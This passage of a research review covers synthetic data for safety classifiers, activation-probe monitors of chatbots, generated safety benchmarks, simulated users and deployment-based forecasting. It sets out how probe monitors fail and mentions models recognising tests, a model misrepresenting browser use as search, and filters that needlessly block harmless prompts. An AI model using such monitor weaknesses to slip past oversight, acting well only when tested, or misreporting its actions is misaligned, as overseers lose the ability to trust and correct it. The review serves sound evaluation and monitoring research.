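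Some of these failures would be easy to repair. For BankBot, a random forest classifier caught only 39% of the malware but had an AUC of 0.98. It ranked nearly all the malware above the harmless apps, so a small real sample would be enough to find a better threshold. For Locker, two classifiers had AUCs of 0.38 and 0.35. They tended to give real malware lower scores than harmless apps, so the relationships they had learned were wrong and no threshold could help.

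The researchers trained the generator on only 50 real records each for BankBot and Locker, and checked its output by eye. For Airpush they used 150 records and three passes through them instead of one, which may explain the better result, although the families also differ in other ways. Adding generated malware to the real training data changed accuracy by at most two points. This comparison is slightly biased towards the mixture because its test set also contained generated malware.

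The health-advice guardrail did not have this problem because its generated training set contained both classes and its real traffic came from language models. A developer can remove the shortcut by generating both classes in the same way, but that alone does not make either class realistic.

### False alarms by dialect

Balancing what posts mention does not correct for differences in how people write them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes research from 2019 in which classifiers trained on human-labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to label it offensive, so part of the error came from the labels. In a newer test, reported in *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model still had a higher false-alarm rate for African American English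 than for standard English at almost every threshold.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) reports large gaps between dialects in how often prompt filters for image generators block harmless prompts. One filter, PromptGuard, blocked 44% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23 percentage points more than in Standard American English. Another blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 points more often. The gaps were close to zero for Indian English. Adding a comparable number of typos did not have the same effect, so the filters were reacting to dialect and not just to unusual spelling.

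### False alarms by group

Gaps between groups are harder to interpret. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guardrails on sentences from the web. All three flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people:

| | Transgender | Cisgender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38% | 22% |
| MD-Judge | 48% | 33% |
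| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 44% |

These rates include correct flags as well as false alarms, and every sentence had already triggered at least one filter for cleaning training data. In the most extreme case, Llama Guard flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26% for other regions. But a list of sexual words had already caught 99% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, so many may come from pornographic pages. The 96% rate is therefore weak evidence of how Llama Guard treats ordinary mentions of Central Americans.

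Better evidence that many of the flags were mistakes comes from two annotators, who judged 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of the content that guardrails flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so the share of mistaken flags may be lower in ordinary text.

The choice of test items can also create a gap in refusal rates between groups. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. It warns that raw refusal rates are misleading because groups are unevenly represented among the toxic and harmless items.

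*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) controlled for this by changing only the group in otherwise identical sentences, which isolates the effect of the mention. Without that control, the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When only the group changed, gaps in false alarms shrank towards zero. Flagging reclaimed slurs still silences people who use them about themselves, but the remedy is additional harmless examples of that usage rather than additional harmless mentions of the group. Gaps in missed hate speech did not shrink, as the classifiers caught a hateful sentence about one group but missed the same sentence about another.

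## Activation probes trained on generated conversations

An *activation probe* classifies the numbers that a language model computes while processing a text, whereas toxicity filters and guardrails usually classify the text itself. Developers use probes to monitor chatbots, for example to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes usually learn from generated conversations, so they can pick up the same kinds of spurious links as text classifiers.

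### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. In Llama-3.3-70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. Training a simple probe takes four steps:

1. Run labelled conversations through the model and record the activations at one layer. The model is *frozen*, meaning that its own weights do not change.
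2. Average the lists for all the tokens in a conversation, which gives one list per conversation.
3. Fit a logistic regression that learns a weight for each number. The weighted sum is the conversation's score.
4. Choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

A chatbot computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them adds almost no computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its probes need about a millionth of the computation used by separate language models of similar accuracy.

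Checkervarty (2026) writes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that the training conversations are almost always generated, because labelled examples are scarcest for the behaviour that developers most want to detect. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, for instance, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models. Half were requests for information about biological weapons and half were harmless.

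Researchers usually report a probe's *AUROC*, the share of positive–negative pairs that the probe ranks correctly. This is the same measure as the AUC in the toxicity results. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AUROC is a poor guide to performance when false alarms must be rare. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of about 0.92, but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of the others. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, it would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms.

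### Balanced labels with a hidden link

Suppose a training set has 200 high-stakes conversations and 200 low-stakes ones, and half of the 400 are about medicine. Both marginals are balanced. But if 180 of the medical conversations are high-stakes and only 20 are low-stakes, a probe that detects only medicine gets 90% of the labels right. On a hospital chatbot's conversations, which are all medical, its AUROC would be 0.5.

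When two possible labels agree on every training example, the data cannot show which one the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing*. The remedy is to add examples on which the two labels differ.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, gives a clear example. Researchers had trained probes to tell whether a prompt comes from a test of the model or from an ordinary user. The test prompts are usually in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, and the users' prompts are not. Devbunova trained a probe on 1,076 prompts of each kind with matched lengths, then rewrote users' prompts in benchmark format. Another probe learned from all four combinations of source and format. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test:

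| | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, conversational | Users' prompts, conversational | Users' prompts, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the usual two kinds | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The original probe had learned the format. The improved probe may still have learned something other than the prompt's purpose, because all the conversational tests came from one dataset and one language model did all the rewriting.

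Probes can also depend on phrasing and on single words. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes that detect malicious requests were over 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of these harmless requests as malicious. Rephrasing the requests restored accuracy to 83–100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of another set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

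A better training set reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on 450 prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe requests. On held-out prompts from this set, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

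### Generating high-stakes conversations in pairs

McKenzie and colleagues tried to prevent such links when they built their training set. They call a conversation *high-stakes* if the model's actions or answers could have serious real-world consequences. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They therefore generated the data in stages:

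1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject and the same kinds of people.
2. For each pair, it wrote two messages that were as similar as possible, with the same tone, language, style and approximate length.
3. GPT-4o rated every message's stakes from 1 to 10. The researchers removed those with middling ratings and those that GPT-4o was unsure about.
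4. They trained a classifier on word counts and removed the messages that depended most on telltale words.

In one pair, an anxious resident asks how a coastal town can stop a chemical plant from dumping waste, and an anxious teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The final set had about 8,000 messages.

The design controlled the features that the researchers chose to vary. A probe trained on messages in one language, length, tone or style worked about as well on the others. But the word-count classifier could still predict the label from individual words with 88.9% accuracy on the training data. "Crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor", "simple" and even "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

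### Performance on outside conversations

The researchers tested the probe on six outside datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues and social media posts about mental health. Five contained text written by people or drawn from real use, and one was generated. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out messages from the training generator and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from under 1% to about 8%. A classifier trained on word frequencies did much worse on the outside data, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

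GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers again removed the ambiguous cases, so ordinary traffic would probably be harder for the probes. The labels seem reasonable, because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of a sample and with each other on 78%.

Some of the probe's errors involved words that the word-count classifier had relied on. The probe flagged as high-stakes a message from a person who had collected a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and asked whether this was wrong. Without the word "emergency", it classified the message as low-stakes. The phrase "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious situation. Removing the worst examples had evidently weakened these associations but not eliminated them.

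Other errors came from combinations that were rare or absent in training. The probe often missed cases like a routine request for a stock price that is high-stakes because the answer guides live trading.

Training on a few examples from the setting where the probe will be used can reduce these errors. McKenzie and colleagues took the probe trained on generated data and trained it further on samples from four of the outside sources, half of the samples being high-stakes. As few as 32 samples improved its AUROC on new conversations from these sources, and with more samples it outperformed the best prompted language model. The generated data was still useful, because probes trained only on the outside samples did much worse when there were few samples and somewhat worse even with 256.

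### What 590 examples add to 80

Checkervarty tested how many generated conversations a probe needs for three concepts: whether the stakes are high, whether a chatbot's reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. The 14 test sets contained a total of 6,462 conversations.

Most tests for the two concepts about replies pair the same user message with one positive and one negative reply, so a probe that detects only the topic does no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

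Four language models each wrote 600 conversations for every concept, using prompts that described the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty then trained probes on between 10 and 590 of them, using the activations of Gemma-3-27B. The table gives the range across the four generators:

| | High stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 80 examples | 0.911–0.925 | 0.802–0.892 | 0.602–0.803 |
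| AUROC, 590 examples | 0.926–0.948 | 0.857–0.907 | 0.710–0.932 |
| Loss from using 80 instead of 590 | 0.007–0.024 | 0.013–0.055 | 0.076–0.208 |

The concept and test set together accounted for 42–45% of the variation in how quickly probes improved, while the generator, the probed model and the amount of detail in the prompt accounted for less than 10%.

### Coverage

Instruction following needs more data mainly because it can fail in different ways. The six test sets included needless refusals, answers based on a stereotype, answers that contradicted a supplied document, and replies that repeated an earlier answer. *Coverage* here means how well the training set represents all the kinds of conversation the probe will be used on.

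Checkervarty measured its effect by training probes on one kind of conversation, on a mixture of all kinds, and on the mixture without the kind used in the test. The middle columns show the median number of generated examples needed to achieve half of the possible improvement. The last two columns show how much of the mixture's improvement remained without the tested kind.

| | Examples of the tested kind alone | Examples of all kinds mixed | Improvement kept, generated data | Improvement kept, real data |
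|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 7 | 8 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% | 76% |
| Instruction followed | 11 | 117 | 67% | 51% |

Each kind is about equally easy to learn by itself. Examples of one kind of high-stakes situation also teach the probe about the other kinds, but examples of one kind of failure to follow instructions teach it much less about the others.

More examples of the same kinds cannot supply a missing combination of features. Suppose every reply in the training set either answers the question properly or refuses it. Every reply that fails to follow the instruction is then a refusal, even with ten thousand examples. The set lacks replies that answer fluently but ignore the instruction, and a few dozen of those would help more than thousands of extra refusals. In Checkervarty's tests on real data, a probe trained only on refusals performed close to chance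 on every other kind of instruction failure.

Extra data can make a probe worse. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote conversations about following instructions without a description of the kinds needed, the probe's AUROC was 0.778 after training on 80 examples and 0.712 after training on 590. The probe may have fitted the generator's narrow range more closely as the number of examples grew. When the same generator was given the description, the probe's AUROC reached 0.879.

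A developer can estimate the need for coverage from a generated set alone. Let *K* be the number of kinds and T the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The mixed set then needs roughly

1 + 2 × (*K* − 1) × (1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. If the kinds transfer perfectly, T is 1 and the multiplier is 1. If they do not transfer at all, T is 0.5 and the multiplier is *K*. The formula was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets with real data, but only 8 of 13 with generated data. For instruction following, generated data gave a typical T of 0.80 and so a multiplier of 3, when the measured one was about 6.

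Covering every kind of example is not enough if the generated examples are unrealistic. Probes for all three concepts levelled off at an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 with real examples of the tested kind, but probes for instruction following levelled off at about 0.84 with generated ones. Basing the prompts on real samples raised the final AUROC by up to 0.23 on some test sets, which more examples from the old prompts could not do.

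These results cover only three concepts, and the descriptions given to the generators drew on knowledge of the test sets. A developer who cannot describe the real traffic would probably do worse.

Training data can also cover too narrow a range of lengths. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) found that probes for cyberattack requests often failed on long prompts when trained only on short ones. One reason is that some probes average their scores over all tokens. Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A prompt containing a 50-token harmful passage averages 2 if it is 100 tokens long, but −0.97 if it is 10,000 tokens long. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens or passage did much better on long prompts. Generalising to other changes, such as conversations with several turns, also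 required more varied training data.

### A handful of positive examples

A developer trying to detect a rare behaviour may have thousands of normal examples but only a few real cases of it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this situation with spam emails and dishonest answers.

Balancing the classes would have required discarding nearly all the normal (negative) examples. With one to ten positive examples, using all the negatives instead raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. Using all the negatives helped less on text-message spam, which was not in the training data. With one to ten positives, AUROC on text messages rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3 percentage points.

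Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the real examples. Adding a modest amount helped about as much as doubling the real positives. Using it to increase the positives 10 or 20 times made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the researchers suggest that the probes began to learn the generator's style. All the negatives were real, so that style would predict the spam label, much as it did in the malware data.

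### Responses from another model

A probe that monitors a chatbot's replies can be trained on replies from the chatbot itself or on *off-policy* replies, which come from another source, such as another model. Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied off-policy replies in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation*. According to Checkervarty's summary, the effect of the data generation method varied greatly between behaviours and was largest for those defined by the intent behind a response rather than by its surface form.

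A plausible reason is that the same words can reflect different intentions. "The meeting is on Tuesday" might be an honest mistake or a lie. If another model wrote the sentence, the monitored model only reads it, and its activations may not resemble those it would have when lying. Which model wrote a reply should matter less if the label depends on visible features, such as whether the reply contains a list.

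Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing the gap between subject areas may require much more diverse training data. Having the monitored model write its own replies would therefore not make up for missing kinds of conversation.

### Where generated data sufficed

Generated conversations worked best when the label depended on the situation and one kind of example transferred to the others. Checkervarty's probes for high stakes, trained on 590 examples from the detailed prompts, had an average AUROC of 0.98 on medical reports and 0.97 on chatbot conversations, but only 0.82 on tool use. Training on real data from the test sources gave 0.98 across the four high-stakes sets. For harmful replies, the results ranged from 0.97 on everyday dilemmas to 0.74 on a test set drawn from real chatbot conversations. No score on the six instruction tests exceeded 0.88.

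An imperfect probe can still be useful if its alarms only trigger a closer check. McKenzie and colleagues sent the 40% of conversations on which the probe was least certain to a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters. The combination was as accurate as running that model on every conversation.

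## Safety evaluations built from generated cases

Developers also use generated conversations to test finished systems, for example to find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Even if each feature appears in the test prompts as often as it does in real use, the measured failure rate can be wrong if the features are combined in unrealistic ways.

### A failure that needs two features

Suppose 10% of the prompts sent to a chatbot include a pasted document and 10% ask it to take an action, such as sending an email. The chatbot fails on half of the prompts that have both features and on no others. People who paste a document usually want something done with it, so 8% of real prompts have both features. A generator that samples the two features independently includes both in only 10% × 10% = 1% of its prompts.

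| | Both | Document only | Action only | Neither | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 8% | 2% | 2% | 88% | 4% |
| Generated test | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 0.5% |

The test understates the failure rate by a factor of eight, although a check on either feature alone would find nothing wrong.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting some cases more than others. Weights based on single features cannot help here. Both features already have the right frequency, so the usual procedure would leave every weight at 1. More generally, if a prompt's weight is a factor for the document times a factor for the action, weighting never changes the odds ratio between the two features. That ratio is 1 in the test and (8 × 88) / (2 × 2) = 176 in real traffic.

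Weighting each combination of features does work. The weight is the combination's share of real traffic divided by its share of the test, which gives 8 for prompts with both features, 0.22 for those with one and 1.09 for those with neither. The weighted failure rate is 8 × 1% × 50% = 4%.

To calculate these weights, the developer must know how common each combination is in real traffic, and 20 yes/no features have more than a million combinations. Weighting also fails if the generator never produces some of the real cases, as Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) note in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* It also requires that generated prompts with both features cause failures as often as real ones do. The developer therefore needs some real prompts, just as researchers needed some human answers to correct simulated surveys.

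Weighting reduces precision even when the weights are correct. Among 1,000 generated prompts, only about ten have both features, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 240 real prompts.

### Finding failures, ranking systems and estimating rates

The harm done by wrong combinations depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to find a failure only needs the failing combination to turn up at least once. In the example, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 generated prompts is over 99%. The danger is that the generator never produces the failing combination.

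The test still ranks two systems correctly if both fail on the same kinds of prompts. If a second chatbot fails on a quarter of the prompts with both features, its failure rate is half the first one's, both in the test and in real traffic. If it instead fails on 10% of the prompts with exactly one of the features, its failure rate is 0.4% in real traffic and 1.8% in the test, while the first chatbot's rates are 4% and 0.5%. A developer who relied on the test would then choose the first chatbot, even though it fails ten times as often in real traffic.

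Wrong relationships between attributes do the most harm to estimates of failure rates. A failure rate is calculated by multiplying how common each combination of attributes is by how often the system fails on it, then adding the results. A combination that is eight times too rare in the test therefore contributes only an eighth of what it should. When two systems are ranked, this error can affect both equally and cancel out, but it doesn't cancel out in the estimated rate for a single system.

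### A classifier that fails only on real images

Setting aside some of the generated data as a validation set does not solve the problem. Odunlami and colleagues showed this with an extreme case. They took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, had a model describe each one, and used the descriptions to prompt four image generators, which produced 32,200 images. They then trained a classifier on correctly labeled generated images and mislabeled real ones. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on generated images but reached 99.25% on real ones.

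This is possible because a neural network can tell real images from generated ones almost perfectly, so a classifier can apply a different rule to each. A validation set of generated images, however large, contains only cases where the classifier applies the correct rule. Odunlami and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can apply different rules to real and generated images even when their distributions are arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance.

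They also prove that good performance on generated cases carries over to real ones under certain conditions. One is that the generator covers all the real cases and produces none of them far too rarely. Another is that neither the classifier's output nor the true relationship changes abruptly between similar cases, and the real cases are close to generated ones that the classifier gets right. Developers can hardly verify the first condition for realistic data.

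The researchers point out that the extreme classifier, which they deliberately trained on wrong labels, would almost certainly never arise in ordinary training. When they trained 90 ordinary architectures on generated images alone, those with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. Depending on the generator, one error rate explained up to 92% of the variance in the other. This correlation is useful for ranking classifiers, but the two error rates can still differ greatly in size. Activation probes, for example, made far more ranking errors on outside conversations than on new messages from their own generator.

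Ordinary training can also be unpredictable when the generated data miss part of the real distribution. In a simple two-dimensional experiment, the researchers gradually moved the generated points away from the real ones. At one distance, the best training runs still had the lowest possible error on real data while the worst did no better than chance. Performance on generated data did not show which runs did badly on real data.

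### Benchmarks written by language models

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published an early set of model-written safety tests in 2022. The set contains 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as a model's inclination to seek power. People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest, so each category has two versions that should give similar results.

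Models often answered human-written and model-written evaluation questions differently, according to *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a re-examination from a 2024 research programme. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions in that category and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all categories, the average difference between the two versions was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

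A newer model rewrote the questions and cut the average gap to 2–3 points, but only when its prompts listed topics taken from the human-written questions, so much of the gap may have come from differences in topic. Neither version is a reliable standard. The human-written questions contained errors, and a language model gave the original questions an average score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. Both also measure what a model says about itself, which may differ from what it does.

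Generated questions can fit the instructions well and still be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. In CondaQA, a model answers the same question about four slightly different versions of a passage, and the strictest score counts only sets with four correct answers. DROP's score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

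| | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA, all four correct, human-written | 39.5 | 37.2 | 41.9 | 51.2 | 39.5 |
| CondaQA, all four correct, generated | 45.5 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 36.4 | 38.6 |
| DROP, human-written | 59.3 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 50.5 | 57.9 |
| DROP, generated | 81.8 | 84.8 | 90.9 | 74.6 | 75.8 |

All five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions, but their ranking did not change. On CondaQA, Llama went from first place to last. Judging by the percentages, each version had only 43 or 44 sets of passages, so chance could explain much of the reordering. Chance is less likely to explain the large and consistent gap on DROP.

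Checking validity would not have revealed the difference in difficulty. Researchers in the field judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that generated questions follow the guidelines more closely because they are simpler.

Models may also judge difficulty poorly. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had several models rate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All the models struggled to identify the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. A model that cannot recognise a hard question will probably have trouble writing one on request.

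### When generated benchmarks preserve rankings

Whether systems rank in the same order on generated cases as on human ones seems to depend on how the systems differ. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested systems that search a collection of documents and then write an answer. They used about 100 human questions and 100 generated ones for each of four collections. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

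When the systems differed only in how they retrieved text, the two sets of questions produced mostly similar rankings, with an average tau of 0.67 to 0.84 on three measures that compare a system's answer with a reference answer. When the systems used different language models to write the answers, the rankings agreed much less, and tau was sometimes negative. The researchers suggest that the style of the generated questions and answers favoured some models. With only four or five systems in each comparison, a single swap in the ranking changes tau considerably.

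The generated questions also related to the documents differently than human questions did. GPT-4o wrote each one from a single document, and one retrieved passage was often enough to answer it. Human questions were often vaguer and needed several passages. On a score for how well the retrieved passages were ordered, the average tau was only 0.08, because systems did well on the generated questions whatever their retrieval settings.

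Majurski and Matuszek found that benchmarks with questions based on real documents can still reproduce the rankings from human-curated benchmarks, according to *SHELF* (2026). The gap between natural and generated cases can also depend on the measure. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compared 13 models on natural and generated cases in which retrieved documents conflict. The models detected 36% of the natural conflicts and 32% of the generated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their faithfulness scores averaged 0.83 on natural cases and 0.68 on generated ones. The generated cases were harder in this comparison, which included only 27 natural cases.

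Agents that design a whole benchmark have done worse. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents up to 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for each of two expensive tests, one of software repair and one of command-line work. The researchers then ranked ten models with each of the ten substitutes, which put between 41% and 69% of the pairs of models in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing.

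The substitute with the most accurate scores was off by only 3 percentage points on average, but it ordered only 43% of the pairs of models correctly. Another ordered 70% of the pairs correctly among the seven models that the agent building it could test, but only 14% of the pairs that involved one of three hidden models. Wrong relationships between features may explain only part of the failure, because Zhu and colleagues had the agents replace long practical tasks with short questions. The agents included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better.

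### Simulated users

Tests of AI agents often need a user for the agent to talk to, and a language model usually plays that role. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a simulated customer asks an agent to change a flight or return a product, and software checks whether the agent changed a database correctly.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

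The simulators made the agent's job easier by giving all the necessary details at once and staying polite. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of the turns written by people. An agent that cannot cope with a vague or impatient customer would rarely face one in such a test.

Telling the simulator how people behave did not fix this. In a small trial with 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made some features of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human. But the agent's success rates with simulated and real users moved further apart, with the average gap across difficulty levels growing from 18 to 29 percentage points.

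The success rates are also imperfect. The human participants considered the task successful in 71% of the cases the software recorded as failures, and failed or only partly complete in 33% of the cases it recorded as successes.

A simulation can get an agent's overall success rate nearly right while getting the rates at each level of difficulty wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared how often GPT-4o succeeded with simulated users and with Americans on 18 retail tasks. The study chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks on which GPT-4o never succeeded with simulated users to tasks on which it always did, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With Americans the average was 45%, but the gaps at the six levels averaged 15 points. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4o succeeded with 31% of Americans and no simulated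 users. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with 39% of Americans.

Part of this pattern may be regression to the mean. The researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, so some of the "hardest" tasks were probably just unlucky. That would not explain the differences between groups of people, who all drew from the same tasks. In this table, the calibration error is the average gap between success rates with real and simulated users across the six levels of difficulty:

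| Real users | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American English, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| African American English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

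The gap between the two American dialects was 8 points among younger adults and 19 points among those aged 55 and over. A test that varied dialect and age separately could miss how much worse the agent does with older speakers of African American English. That group had only 22 people, so the exact gap among older adults is uncertain, but the overall difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

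Simulated users can also mislead a developer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users but 24% of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy when its real users need it to ask clearer questions.

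Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and level of difficulty. The developer can then check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators.

### Starting from real conversations

A developer with an earlier version of a chatbot already has prompts in which every combination of features has its real frequency. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used such prompts at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave:

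1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared the method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Each challenging prompt is realistic by itself, but the set contains far too many difficult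 cases to be a good basis for forecasting how common failures will be, although it is well suited to finding them.

Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and a similar share of those from simulated deployments. A model that can recognise tests could behave well only in tests, much as the image classifier was right only on generated images.

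The forecasts were still far from exact. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. The largest error was for the behavior of using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

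The method is particularly difficult to apply to agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict, so another model has to simulate the results of its actions. In a trial on coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 12% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of similar actions, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

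Privacy limits what the data can cover. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore provide little information about a failure that occurs only when a user attaches a file.

Outside researchers do not have these private conversations, so the team tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less.

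A random sample of conversations will usually miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Developers still need generated or deliberately difficult prompts to look for such failures, but the share of those prompts that cause a failure is not an estimate of how often it will happen in use.
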